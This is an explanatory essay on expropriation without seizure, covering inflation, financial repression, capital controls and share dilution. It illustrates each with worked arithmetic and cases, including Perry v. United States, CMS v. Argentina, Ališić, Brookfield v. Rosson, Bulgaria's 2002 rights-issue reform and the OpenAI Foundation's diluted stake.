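# Losing property without seizure: dilution, inflation, financial repression and capital controls

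## Legal title, real value and share of the economy

Expropriation without seizure is a loss of property in which the owner keeps the legal title, and remains named on the share register, bank account or land registry, while the value passes to whoever set the terms. A company can issue cheap new shares to insiders, so that each existing share is a claim on a smaller part of the company. Inflation reduces what a fixed sum of money buys. Under financial repression, a government holds savers' returns below the market level and steers their money to itself or to borrowers it favours. Capital controls limit moving money out of a country, a currency or a bank.

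In confiscation, the more familiar kind of loss, somebody takes the title itself by force or decree and does not pay for it in full. Losses that leave the owner's title intact are harder to identify because many of them look like ordinary economic life. Prices rise in most years, and companies often issue shares for good reasons. An owner who ends up poorer may have been swindled or unlucky, or may be poorer only relative to people whose wealth grew faster. Distinguishing these cases also matters for the newer question of how much people with deposits, bonds and shares would keep if AI systems ran most of the economy.

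### What an owner can keep or lose

Legal title is the recognised right to an asset, whatever the asset is worth. Real value is what the asset would buy. An owner's share is the fraction of the economy's total wealth that the asset makes up. Each of these can fall while the other two stay the same.

If a city forces a family to sell its house for a railway line and pays the full price, the family loses the title but keeps the same wealth and the same share of the country's total wealth. If a war halves the value of every asset in a country, measured in food and fuel, owners keep their titles and their shares of the total but can buy only half as much. If a family's savings exactly keep pace with prices for 20 years while the country's total wealth grows by 3% a year beyond inflation, the family can buy as much as it could at the start, but its share of the total falls to about 55% of what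 it was (1 / 1.03^20).

The war and the growing economy are both examples of erosion, a fall in the real value or relative share of a claim while the owner keeps legal title. Erosion can happen without anyone doing anything wrong.

Whether a loss counts as a loss of title can also depend on where the owner stands in a chain of ownership. The IMF's *Recording Uncompensated Asset Seizures in Macroeconomic Statistics* describes a case in which Company A owns Company B, and B owns Company D in another country. The government there seizes D and pays nothing. B has lost its shares in D, so statisticians record a seizure. A still holds the same number of shares in B, so for A they record only a fall in price. The IMF rejects the view that the government has in effect taken D from A, which controlled it all along, partly because national statistics do not merge companies across borders, and partly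 because nobody could trace the causes of price falls through millions of shareholdings. Most people who own company stock through a pension or investment fund are in A's position, so even an outright confiscation would leave them with the same number of units at a lower price.

### Nominal claims, real claims and the real interest rate

A nominal claim, such as a deposit or an ordinary bond, is a right to a fixed sum of money. A real claim, such as ownership of land or company stock, is a right to a thing or to a share of profits. Inflation directly erodes the value of nominal claims, because the sum stays the same while prices rise. The price of land or stock can rise along with other prices, but this is not guaranteed.

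The line between the two is blurred because most companies owe money, and their shareholders indirectly owe it too. Doepke and Schneider's *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (2006) therefore computes a household's net nominal position as its direct money claims minus its direct money debts and its share of the debts of the companies it owns. If companies carry 50 cents of net debt per dollar of stock, someone with $10,000 in bonds and $10,000 in stock has a net nominal position of $5,000. For much of the three decades before 2004, the indirect debt of US households exceeded 25% of the country's annual output.

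For a nominal claim that pays interest, the number that matters is the real interest rate, the interest rate after subtracting inflation. The exact formula divides:

real interest rate = (1 + nominal rate) / (1 + inflation) − 1

Subtracting the inflation rate from the interest rate gives a good approximation of the real return when both rates are low. The result is slightly off because inflation also reduces what the interest can buy.

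Suppose a saver has 100,000 in a deposit that pays 2% a year while prices rise by 5% a year. The real interest rate is roughly −3%, or −2.86% by the exact formula (1.02 / 1.05 − 1). After 20 years, with the interest left in the account, the balance is about 148,600, but goods that cost 100,000 at the start now cost about 265,300. The deposit therefore buys only about 56% of what it bought at the start, even though the balance rose every year, the bank honoured the contract and nobody seized any of the money.

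The UN Statistics Division, in a draft chapter of the 2025 *System of National Accounts* (the international rulebook for economic statistics), defines a "neutral holding gain" as the rise in an asset's value that would keep its purchasing power unchanged. For the saver's first year, that is 5,000. The nominal value of a deposit does not change with prices, so the saver has a "real holding loss" of 5,000. Interest, which the accounts record separately as income, offsets 2,000 of the loss. The UN Statistics Division describes the real holding loss as an implicit transfer of purchasing power from the creditor to the debtor. With a deposit, the debtor is the bank, but the bank has lent the money on, so much of the gain may go to its borrowers.

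According to the same chapter, however, creditors who expect inflation may demand higher interest to compensate, or insist on loans whose repayments rise with prices. A saver who expected 5% inflation and wanted a real return of 2% would need a nominal rate of 7.1%. Inflation that everyone expects therefore need not hurt savers, but they lose when it is higher than they expected or when something stops interest rates from rising enough to compensate.

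### Choosing a baseline

Whether someone has lost depends on the baseline used for comparison. Savings have at least three reasonable baselines: the purchasing power of the money the saver paid in, the return the same money would have earned elsewhere in the market, and a constant share of the economy's wealth. A saver has often lost by one of these baselines but not by another.

A luckier saver deposits 100,000 at 3% while inflation runs at 2%. A comparably safe investment pays 4.5%, and the country's total wealth grows by 2% a year after inflation. After 20 years the deposit has grown to about 180,600.

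| Baseline | Balance needed to match it | Result for the saver |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing power paid in | 148,600 | 22% ahead |
| Market return elsewhere | 241,200 | 25% behind |
| Constant share of total wealth | 220,800 | 18% behind |

All the rows describe the same saver, but a government defending its record would quote the top row and a critic would quote the middle one.

Purchasing power is the least demanding of these baselines and the easiest to measure, although the result depends on the price index, and a pensioner's shopping may not resemble the average. The market baseline captures losses that purchasing power misses, but it is easy to abuse. Nearly every depositor in history has lost if the comparison is with the stock market's best decades. The comparison is fair only if the alternative was open to the owner at the time and carried similar risk. The weakness of the constant-share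 baseline is that a share can shrink simply because somebody else built something new. This baseline matters most for goods that growth cannot multiply, such as well-located land or votes in a company.

*Dynamic Competition for Sleepy Deposits* (Egan, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of competition between US banks to estimate their average markup, the margin a bank keeps on deposits after its costs. The estimate is about 0.68 percentage points a year, or 680 on a deposit of 100,000. The markup was about 0.31 points when short-term interest rates were near zero and 1.27 points in 2023, after those rates had passed 5%. Depositors can therefore earn more interest than before while falling further behind what a more competitive market would have paid them.

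### Three questions about any loss

Statistical agencies sort losses by type. The European Commission's *Other Flows*, the part of the EU's accounting rules that covers changes in wealth without a transaction, lists drought under catastrophic losses and has separate categories for uncompensated seizures and real holding losses. Taxes and fines do not count as seizures. Neither does a lender's repossession of a house, because the borrower agreed to that possibility in advance.

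These categories are useful, but they leave out who was responsible. A bond that loses value because a government chose to inflate away its debts gets the same kind of entry as a painting that has gone out of fashion. Courts have their own tests for when lost value amounts to a taking. A working test for the economic question needs only three parts. Did another party gain? Did that party set the terms? Could the owner refuse, or leave? Erosion becomes expropriation without seizure when the answers are yes, yes and no. Four cases show how it works:

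- **A bad harvest:** farmers elsewhere may gain from higher prices, but nobody set the terms of the weather, so this is misfortune.
- **A voted tax:** the state gains and sets the terms, but taxpayers agreed through a vote, though that is thin consent for anyone on the losing side.
- **A rigged share issue:** insiders gain, they set the price, and small shareholders can neither block the issue nor sell before it, so this is expropriation without seizure.
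- **A surprise inflation:** debtors gain and savers get no chance to leave, so it qualifies to the extent that those who gained also controlled the money.

Inflation is hard to classify because the same episode can be judged in two ways, depending on who gains. Doepke and Schneider find that in the United States both the government and young middle-class households with fixed-rate mortgages gain from unexpected inflation. The government may have helped make the policy that caused the inflation, but the households did not, and their gain is a windfall even though it comes from the same savers.

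The third question is the hardest to answer in practice. It depends on whether leaving would have saved the value, since almost any owner can formally leave by selling the shares or closing the account. A shareholder who learns of a rigged share issue after the price has dropped can still sell, but still bears the loss.

### Passive owners

The people most exposed to such losses are passive owners, who hold a claim but neither manage the asset nor set the rules that govern it. They include depositors, bondholders, pensioners and small shareholders. In the United States, Pallotti notes, wealthier, middle-aged and elderly households hold most nominal assets, so passive owners are not necessarily poor.

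In *The Separation of Ownership and Control* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means distinguished owning a business from having power over it, giving the example of a child who legally owns a company but has almost no say in it. With the lawyer Adolf Berle, he then argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that shareholders of large American companies were in much the same position. The summary of *The Structure of Ownership and the Theory of the Firm* restates their reasoning that managers and owners do not naturally want the same things, and that when ownership is spread over many people, the typical shareholder lacks the power to oversee the managers, who therefore get their way.

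Even a diligent small shareholder has little financial reason to challenge insiders who divert company money. Someone who owns one ten-thousandth of a company loses 100 when insiders divert a million. An afternoon with a lawyer costs more than that, and if the challenge succeeds, the other owners collect 99.99% of the benefit.

Depositors, by contrast, can each move an account alone, but few do. Egan and colleagues estimate that about 94% of US depositors do not shop for a bank in a given year. In their records of 12 million accounts, fewer than a fifth of closures came from people looking for better terms. Most followed a move, a death or disuse of the account. Somewhat more depositors shop when interest rates rise and they have more to gain.

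Part of the explanation may be that the loss is hard to see. A standard survey question by the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, which the Richmond Fed reprints, asks how much the money in a savings account paying 1% will buy after a year of 2% inflation. The right answer is "less than today". The FINRA Foundation, which surveys Americans' financial knowledge, found that the proportion answering its inflation question correctly rose by five percentage points after 2021, and by ten among people aged 18 to 34. Inflation was high in those years, so people may have learned from their own losses.

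The cost of switching does not fully explain why savers accept low rates either. Cirelli and Olafsson (2025) studied households that could move money between low-rate and high-rate deposits instantly and for free, and most barely responded to the difference in rates. Wealthy households were roughly ten times more responsive than the average, and they earned about two percentage points more on their liquid savings than households with little wealth. If that gap lasted 20 years, the wealthier saver would end up with nearly 50% more than a poorer saver who started with the same amount. By the three-question test this is not expropriation, because the households were free to move their money. The case would be much closer if the bank had hidden the better rate, or if the state had forbidden anyone to offer one.

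## When the law treats lost value as a taking

Courts mostly protect title to an asset or, for a money claim, the amount stated in the contract, but seldom what either is worth. A city that takes a house for a railway line must pay the owner its price, but a government that halves the purchasing power of a bond usually owes the bondholder nothing. Similarly, a shareholder has no right to last month's share price, and a lender has no right to the goods that the sum owed used to buy.

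### Monetary nominalism

Monetary nominalism is the rule that a borrower who owes 100 can settle the debt with 100 units of the current legal money, whatever those units buy on the day. The lender has no claim for purchasing power lost to inflation. Likewise, if prices halve during a loan of 100,000, the borrower still owes 100,000, even though that sum now buys twice as much.

John Perry, an American bondholder who argued his own case before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Perry v. United States* (1935), said that in an ordinary loan the debtor bears the risk that money gains value and the creditor bears the risk that it loses value.

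The main advantage of the rule is certainty, because anyone can check whether a borrower has paid 100. A court would have to choose a price index and a starting date before it could check whether the borrower had returned the same purchasing power. The drawback is that a creditor whose only right is to 100 units has received everything once they arrive, so a court has no loss to consider. Judges have sometimes refused to accept this, as German courts did for certain debts after the hyperinflation of 1923. Usually, though, they leave creditors to protect themselves in the contract, for example by linking the debt to prices, lending in a foreign currency or, as many did for a long time, asking for gold.

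### The gold clause cases

Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty bond, issued in 1918 to help pay for the First World War. The US government had promised to repay it "in United States gold coin of the present standard of value". A gold dollar then contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure, so the clause protected lenders if the government later put less gold in a dollar. It did so in three steps:

1. In the spring of 1933, the government withdrew gold coin from circulation and banned its export except under licence.
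2. On June 5, 1933, Congress passed a Joint Resolution declaring gold clauses to be against public policy. Debtors, including the government itself, could now pay dollar for dollar in any legal tender.
3. On January 31, 1934, the president cut the gold content of the dollar to 15 5/21 grains, a reduction of about 41%.

When Perry presented his bond that May, the Treasury offered him $10,000 in ordinary currency. He wanted $16,931.25, the number of new dollars that contained the promised weight of gold (10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15 5/21).

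The Supreme Court decided several gold clause cases together in February 1935, and private creditors lost outright. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co.*, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes treated a gold clause as a promise to pay money, not a contract to deliver gold as a commodity. The clause therefore fell under Congress's power over the currency, to which private contracts had always been subject.

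Hughes reasoned differently about the government's own bonds. The Constitution lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States". If a later Congress could change the standard of payment, he argued, it could also change the amount, and the government's credit would be "an illusory pledge". The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids anyone to question the validity of the public debt. He concluded that Congress had exceeded its powers when it cancelled the clause in Perry's bond.

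Perry still got nothing beyond the face value, because Hughes treated damages as a separate question. A creditor can recover only what he has lost, so Hughes asked what the gold coins would have been worth to Perry in 1934. Perry could not have exported them without a licence or sold them on a free market at home, and the Court considered those restrictions lawful. Inside the country, a gold dollar bought the same amount as a paper one. Perry had not tried to show any loss of buying power, so paying him the extra $6,931.25 would have been "an unjustified enrichment".

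The dispute was partly about the baseline. Perry compared his payment with the gold he had been promised, while Hughes used purchasing power, the least demanding baseline. Hughes's choice is defensible if the clause was only meant to protect lenders from real losses. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone agreed that Perry should get nothing, but wrote that the government would have owed the full gold value, regardless of what dollars could buy, if it had not used its powers over money.

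Stone also identified the weakest step in Hughes's argument. The restrictions on gold did not stop Perry from accepting and spending more paper dollars. Only the Joint Resolution did that, and Hughes had found it invalid for bonds like Perry's. Stone added that it would not help Perry to hear that he had an inviolable right when the Court was denying him any remedy. Justice McReynolds, dissenting with three colleagues, called the effect of the legislation "confiscation of property rights".

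If Perry's loss is measured against the gold he was promised, his case meets the three-question test for expropriation without seizure, because the government gained, set the terms, and had kept bondholders from getting out by banning gold exports. The ban also helped reduce their damages to zero, because gold that nobody can freely sell abroad is worth no more than its official value at home.

### Indirect expropriation and *CMS v. Argentina*

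Foreign investors often have protections that Perry lacked. In an investment treaty, each country promises to compensate investors from the other if it expropriates their property, and investors can usually take a dispute to independent arbitrators. The protection normally extends to indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps title but the government takes away most of what makes the property useful.

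Arbitrators disagree about how much an investor must lose. The usual standard is "substantial deprivation". The tribunal in *Metalclad v. Mexico* was willing to count the loss of a "significant part" of the economic benefit an owner could reasonably expect. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which dealt with claims arising from the 1979 revolution, required interference with fundamental rights of ownership. A collapse in profits could meet the *Metalclad* wording even if the owner kept every ownership right.

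That difference mattered in *CMS Gas Transmission Company v. The Argentine Republic*, which arbitrators at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, decided in 2005. CMS, an American company, had invested in TGN, an Argentine gas transporter. TGN could calculate its tariffs in dollars and raise them with inflation. Its licence barred the government from freezing tariffs, or from changing the basic rules without TGN's written consent. During the economic crisis that began in 2000, Argentina stopped both the dollar calculation and the inflation adjustments.

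In a simplified example, a company charges 10 dollars for a service, and the government converts the charge to 10 pesos when a peso is worth a dollar. If the peso then falls to a third of a dollar, the company earns about $3.33 for the same service. It keeps its pipelines, licence and customers, but any dollar debts it has are as large as before.

The tribunal found no expropriation. It accepted Argentina's argument that the investor still fully owned and controlled the investment and that the government did not run the company from day to day. The size of the financial loss played no part in that finding.

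Argentina lost the case anyway, because the treaty also required "fair and equitable treatment". The government argued that no country can freeze its laws in time, and that devaluation had ample precedent, including in the United States in the 1930s. The tribunal replied that a state can change its legal framework, but cannot abandon it altogether after making specific commitments to the contrary. CMS did not have to prove bad faith. *CMS v. Argentina*, a case record kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists a claim of $261.1 million and an award of $133.2 million.

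CMS did much better than Perry had, although neither had lost title to anything. But CMS could rely on a treaty that covered American investors in Argentina. The treaty did not cover Argentines who owned shares in the same pipeline, or Argentine savers whose dollar deposits the government converted into pesos during the same crisis.

### Frozen savings in the former Yugoslavia

Ordinary depositors won at the European Court of Human Rights in *Ališić and Others v. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Serbia, Slovenia* (2014). Yugoslavia had been short of hard currency, so its banks attracted foreign-currency deposits with a state guarantee and interest that often exceeded 10% a year. Between 1984 and 1991, the Sarajevo bank used by two of the applicants sent about 245 million German marks to Ljubljana and received only 41 million back. At the end of 1991, it owed savers about 250 million marks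 but had less than 350,000 in its vault.

Yugoslavia was already restricting withdrawals when it broke apart. The breakup left some savers with deposits at local branches of banks based in another new country. Two of the applicants had saved with the Sarajevo bank, which had become a branch of a Slovenian one, and the third had used the Bosnian branch of a Serbian bank. Slovenia later moved most of the Slovenian bank's assets to a new bank, and Serbia made the Serbian bank write off large debts owed by state-owned and socially owned companies. The three applicants had balances ranging from about 4,700 to 130,000 marks, and they could not use the money for more than 20 years.

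The European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions and sets separate conditions for depriving people of property and for controlling its use. The judges acknowledged that a freeze this long might amount to deprivation. But they decided the savers had not formally lost their savings, because the claims were still legally valid and the governments accepted in principle that depositors should get their money. The judges also declined to call the freeze a clear case of de facto expropriation.

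The European Court of Human Rights avoided the problem of classification by asking whether the governments had struck a fair balance between the public interest and the savers' rights. This test gave governments considerable discretion. The Court accepted that none of the new countries could have allowed everyone to withdraw at once, and in an earlier case it had approved Serbia's plan to repay other savers gradually. But it found that Slovenia and Serbia had no good reason to leave these applicants waiting indefinitely, particularly when they had found ways to repay other groups. According to the Court's legal summary of the case, both countries had to let everyone in the applicants' position recover their savings.

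Some holders of old Yugoslav savings did not benefit. In 1998 a Bosnian saver named Landika had his deposit automatically moved to a special account and converted into privatisation certificates. PILA's *ECtHR Finds Slovenia Not Liable for Savings Transferred to Bosnian Privatisation Accounts* (2026) reports that the Court found Slovenia not liable for those savings. The *Ališić* applicants had been unable to use their money for two decades, but they still had a valid claim against the old banks.

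### Who can sue over diluted shares

In company law, a small shareholder may be unable to recover a loss because the right to sue belongs to the company. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, distinguishes between two kinds of shareholder lawsuit. In a direct suit, shareholders claim for their own loss and keep what they win. In a derivative suit, they sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company.

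When a company sells new shares for too little, the company itself is shortchanged, so shareholders usually challenge the dilution through a derivative suit, on the company's behalf. In *Gentile v. Rossette* (2006), however, the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue directly when a controlling shareholder had used that control to get the shares. It reasoned that the company had overpaid in stock and that the outside shareholders had separately lost cash value and voting power to the controller.

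The Delaware Supreme Court overruled *Gentile* in *Brookfield Asset Management, Inc. v. Rosson* (2021). Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, owned 51% of TerraForm Power, a wind and solar company, and had placed four of its senior managers on the seven-member board. The shareholders' complaint, which the court had to presume true at that stage, alleged that TerraForm wanted to buy a Spanish energy company and had enough cash and borrowing capacity to pay for most or all of it, but that Brookfield steered it towards selling new shares instead.

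TerraForm first planned a public offering, with Brookfield promising to buy whatever other investors did not. In June 2018 it dropped that plan and sold all $650 million of new shares to Brookfield at $10.66 each. That price was an average over five days in February that included the two lowest closing prices in almost two years. A committee of directors from outside Brookfield approved the sale but never received advice on whether a private sale to Brookfield was fair. Brookfield's stake rose to 65.3%. By January 2020, the shares it had bought were worth about $400 million more than it had paid, although part of that gain may have come from later growth in the business.

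In July 2020, Brookfield affiliates bought all the TerraForm shares that Brookfield did not already own. TerraForm's legal claims, including the claim that Brookfield had underpaid, then belonged to the acquirer, so the trial court dismissed the derivative claims. The former shareholders could continue only if they could sue directly, and the Supreme Court ruled that they could not.

The ruling makes sense for the loss of value, because if a controller pays the company what it should have paid for the shares, every outside shareholder's stake regains its value. It makes less sense for control dilution, because money paid to the company does not restore shareholders' lost voting power. It also depends on someone being left to bring the company's claim. Shareholders can still challenge a buyout by arguing that the price left out the value of a pending lawsuit, but that is a separate claim and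 can be harder to prove.

### The case against compensating every loss

The best defence of these rules is that governments and companies could hardly function if they had to pay for every loss of value they caused. When a central bank raises interest rates, existing bonds fall in price, and it cannot compensate every bondholder. A company cannot refund its shareholders each time an acquisition goes badly. Compensating people for inflation would be especially awkward, because a government that printed money to do so would create more inflation. Fairness would also seem to require creditors to give back their gains when prices fall.

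The gold clause cases show how much compensation could cost. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, about $12 billion of federal gold-clause debt was outstanding when it ruled. Paying every holder at Perry's rate would have cost about $8.3 billion more, when the whole public debt was about $28.5 billion. But by Perry's baseline, the bondholders lost that same $8.3 billion. If a court refuses compensation because the total is too high, a government that breaks its promise to millions of people is less likely to have to pay than one that breaks its promise to a few.

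The most serious objection to protecting only the title and the number is that it shows anyone who wants other people's wealth which method to use. A government can devalue its currency and stop people from moving money abroad, then repay its bonds at face value. A controlling shareholder can buy cheap new shares and later buy out the shareholders entitled to sue. Either method may be much safer in court than open seizure. But the cases do not prove that anyone chose a method for this reason. Argentina was in an economic collapse, and the Delaware court never decided whether Brookfield had paid too little.

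The defence is a convincing argument against compensating every loss automatically, but it does not justify ignoring a loss just because the owner kept the title. The arbitrators in *CMS* asked whether the government had broken a specific commitment, and the judges in *Ališić* asked whether a few people had borne an excessive burden. Neither decision stops a country from devaluing its currency or limiting withdrawals during a banking crisis. Hughes could have asked the same question as the arbitrators, since by his own account the government had broken a specific commitment.

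Even a more generous rule would leave out many passive owners. Most savers never negotiate with their bank or government, so they have no promise about their money's purchasing power to enforce in court.

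## Share issues that move value from outside owners to insiders

A company can create more shares, which exposes its shareholders to a risk that depositors do not face. The company's charter, its founding document, usually sets a maximum number of shares. In the United States, the board of directors can generally issue shares up to that maximum, choose who may buy them and set the price. Raising the maximum requires a shareholder vote. Stock exchanges add their own limits. The New York Stock Exchange, for example, requires a shareholder vote on many share issues that would increase the number of shares by 20% or more.

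A shareholder vote is little protection against someone who controls the board and most of the votes, since that person can approve a share issue and then buy the shares. A vote does seem to help when managers need other people's support. The finance researcher Clifford Holderness, whose work Fried and Spamann (2019) discuss in *Cheap-Stock Tunneling Around Preemptive Rights*, found that share prices tend to rise when a company announces an issue that needs shareholder approval and to fall when no approval is needed. Without a vote, investors may worry that managers will sell shares cheaply to insiders, or just that they will waste the money.

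### Value dilution and control dilution

Suppose a company is worth 100 million and has 10 million shares, so each share is worth 10. A controlling shareholder owns 9 million and an outsider owns 1 million. The company issues 10 million new shares, and the outsider buys none.

If other investors pay the fair price of 10, the company receives 100 million in cash. It is now worth 200 million and has 20 million shares, so each is still worth 10. The outsider's stake falls from 10% to 5% of the company but is worth 10 million, as before.

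If the controller buys all the new shares at 2, the company receives 20 million. It is then worth 120 million, or 6 per share, and the outsider has lost 4 million. The controller now has 19 million shares worth 114 million, or 94 million after subtracting the 20 million paid for the new ones, which is a gain of 4 million.

When a company issues new shares to insiders, an outside owner suffers control dilution, a fall in their percentage of the votes, whether the shares sell at fair value or below it. The outsider also suffers value dilution, a fall in the worth of their existing shares, only if the new ones sell below fair value. Control dilution matters little to an owner whose votes never decided anything. But if major decisions need 80% approval, an owner whose stake falls from 25% to 15% loses a veto, even if the new shares sold at fair value.

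Atanasov, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Does Law Affect Finance?*, give a general formula for the fraction of their wealth that outside owners lose:

loss = d × i / (1 + i) × (1 − k)

Here d is the discount from fair value, i is the number of new shares divided by the number of old ones, and k is the fraction of their proportional share of the issue that the outside owners buy. In the example, d is 0.8, i is 1 and k is 0, so the loss is 40%. If the outsider had bought half of a proportional share, the loss would have been 20%. A controller who can issue nine new shares for every old one at a price close to zero can take about 90% of what the outsiders own.

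Minimum-price rules limit the discount, d, and votes on large issues limit the issue size, i. A minimum price is hard to set because nobody observes fair value directly. If investors expect the controller to cheat them, the market price will be below fair value, so shares issued at that price can still be too cheap.

### Pre-emptive rights

A pre-emptive right lets existing shareholders buy new shares before anyone else, in proportion to what they already own, so k can rise to 1. Many countries grant this right by default, though the United States no longer does, and shareholders can often vote to waive it. Listed companies usually honor it through a rights issue, which gives every shareholder the right to buy a certain number of new shares at the offer price.

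In the example, the outsider could buy 1 million of the new shares at 2 each. That would cost 2 million and leave the outsider with 2 million shares worth 12 million, so the low price would do no harm. An outsider who could not find 2 million in cash would still lose 4 million. Tradable rights can solve this problem, because the right to pay 2 for a share that will soon be worth 6 is worth 4, and selling a million rights at that price would recover the whole loss. But the outsider needs a buyer willing to pay a fair price, and in a company whose shares rarely trade, the only interested buyer may be the controller.

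Owners with enough cash may also refuse cheap shares because they fear a freezeout, a buyout that small shareholders cannot reject. If the controller is likely to force them out later at a low price, buying more shares increases their likely loss. Atanasov and colleagues therefore argue that pre-emptive rights work properly only alongside rules on buyouts.

Fried and Spamann identify a different weakness that remains even if everyone is rational and has plenty of cash. Suppose a controller owns 50 of an unlisted company's 100 shares, and 50 small shareholders own one each. The company's assets are worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and only the controller knows which. The company offers 100 new shares at $0.37 each, and shareholders may buy one for every share they already hold. If the assets are worth $100, the new shares are a bargain, because each share will be worth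 about $0.69 after the issue. If the assets are worthless, anyone who buys is overpaying.

The controller buys only when the shares are a bargain, and then also buys any that the others leave. The small shareholders have to guess whether the shares are a bargain. In equilibrium, where nobody could expect to do better by choosing differently, about 17 of the 50 buy. If the company is worth $100, the small shareholders together lose $10.40. Without pre-emptive rights, the controller could have issued itself free shares and taken $25. If the company is worthless, the small shareholders together lose about $2.70, because some of them paid for worthless shares.

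If the controller had to announce its decision first, everyone else could copy it, which would solve this version of the problem. Fried and Spamann know of no country that requires this in unlisted companies. Copying also fails if the controller might pocket the money that the company raises. A controller who gets the money back can afford to buy at a price that is too high for everyone else, so the others can't infer from its decision to buy that the shares are cheap. In a second example, the assets are certainly worth $100, but there is a 50% chance that the controller can divert the proceeds. Most of the small shareholders stay out for fear of this, and they lose $5.56 by doing so even if the controller turns out to be unable to divert anything.

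These amounts depend on the assumptions of the model that produced them. One assumption is that the company never earns an unusual profit on the money it raises, though the prospect of one might persuade more people to buy. Small shareholders in listed companies with a controlling shareholder do tend to buy less than their full entitlement in a rights issue, which gives the model some support. But they would do the same if they were short of cash or had not read the offer.

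Fried (2021), in *Rights Offers and Delaware Law*, writes that courts applying Delaware law often treat a share offer open to all shareholders as equal treatment, which makes it hard for those who did not buy to complain later. A controller may therefore have good reason to include all shareholders in an offer that few of them will dare to accept.

### Bulgaria's 2002 reform

The strongest evidence that the rules matter comes from Bulgaria, which privatised more than a thousand companies in 1998 and listed them on its stock exchange. After the auctions, over 90% of the companies had a shareholder with at least a 20% stake. Companies could issue new shares at any price down to par value, the nominal amount assigned to each share. Owners had pre-emptive rights on paper, but companies gave them little notice, the authorities often failed to enforce even that, and nobody could sell the rights.

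In December 2000 Sofarma, one of the most heavily traded companies on the exchange, announced an issue of new shares at 1 lev each, when its existing shares had been trading at around 13 lev. The issue increased the number of shares by 536%. If 13 lev was the fair value, the formula gives a loss of about 78% for an owner who bought none of the new shares. Small shareholders as a group lost less, roughly a quarter of their wealth in the company, because they took up about two-thirds of their entitlement.

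In 2002 a new government changed the law to require listed companies issuing shares to give every shareholder tradable rights that lasted at least a month. It also tightened the rules on freezeouts, so that a controller needed the regulator to approve the price and a majority of the small shareholders to accept it.

Atanasov and colleagues compared 128 large share issues by listed companies before the 2002 reform with 25 after it. They counted an issue as large if it increased the number of shares by at least 20% in a year, though the median increase before the reform was 177%. Using changes in the largest shareholder's stake, they estimated that small shareholders bought almost none of the new shares on average before the reform and roughly their full proportional share afterwards.

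The new rules did not cover the comparison group, which was 79 large issues by companies that had already left the exchange. Controllers of those companies kept excluding small shareholders, with no significant change after 2002. A stronger economy or a general improvement in business conduct should have reduced exclusion there too, so the comparison makes it much more likely that the law was responsible.

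The researchers used each company's finances and ownership to estimate how likely its controller was to dilute the other owners or take the company off the exchange. They then compared Tobin's q at high-risk and low-risk companies. Tobin's q is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets, and it averaged only 0.51 before the reform. In the first quarter of 2002, when the regulator began enforcing the new rules, the average for high-risk companies rose by 40% or 80% relative to low-risk ones, depending on how the researchers sorted the companies.

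Reported profits at the high-risk companies fell relative to the others. Atanasov and colleagues suspect that controllers who could no longer take value through share issues began to take more from the company's ordinary income, perhaps through deals that favored their other businesses. The researchers could not observe this directly. Investors still valued the companies more highly after the reform.

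The finding about participation is more secure than the one about prices. The government changed the issue rules and the freezeout rules together, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise in value. It also abolished the tax on gains from publicly traded shares, although this applied to high-risk and low-risk companies alike. The median company's shares traded only three times a year, so market prices are a rough guide to value. The researchers had offer prices for only a few issues and could not calculate small shareholders' total losses. A similar law would probably do less in a country where small shareholders were already fairly safe, because their protection in Bulgaria was so weak to begin with.

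### Issues for growth and for pay

Most companies that issue shares are not cheating their existing owners. A young company may have no other way to pay for a factory, and its owners can gain even when the new shares sell for less than they are worth. Suppose the company in the first example sells its controller 10 million shares at 8 and spends the 80 million on a factory worth 120 million. The company is now worth 220 million, or 11 per share, so the outsider is 1 million better off.

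The outsider may still have a complaint. If investors had understood how valuable the factory would be, they would have paid 14 per share. The company could then have raised the same 80 million with about 5.7 million new shares, and the outsider's stake would have been worth 14 million instead of 11 million. The issue left the outsider better off than before, but compared with a sale at a fair price, it gave the controller 3 million of the outsider's profit.

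The second comparison is fair only if someone would have paid 14. A company about to run out of money may have to accept a poor price from the one investor willing to help, and its shareholders may be better off with that deal than without it. This is why it mattered in the TerraForm case that, according to the complaint, the company could have borrowed most or all of the money it needed.

When a company pays staff in shares, it receives work for them instead of cash. This reduces the other shareholders' percentage, but it costs them nothing if the work is worth as much as the shares. The sums can be large but still small relative to the company's value. OpenAI's share-based pay cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That is about 0.2% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors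 reportedly valued the company.

Pay in shares is more suspicious when the people who receive it also decide how much to hand out. *Law and Tunneling* (2011) gives executive pay at Fairchild Corporation, an American company, and a dilutive issue connected with Enron as examples of insiders taking value through shares. In the formula, shares given to an executive in return for nothing useful count as shares sold at a 100% discount.

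### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a for-profit subsidiary. On October 28, 2025, it turned that subsidiary into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

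In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. The new shares therefore made up about 14.3% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of them, its stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%.

By this arithmetic, the round cost the Foundation nothing. The investors valued the company at $730 billion without the new money and $852 billion with it. The Foundation's share fell from 26% to 22.3%, but its stake was worth about $190 billion both before and after the round. Its gain since October had come from a rise in the price of the shares it already owned.

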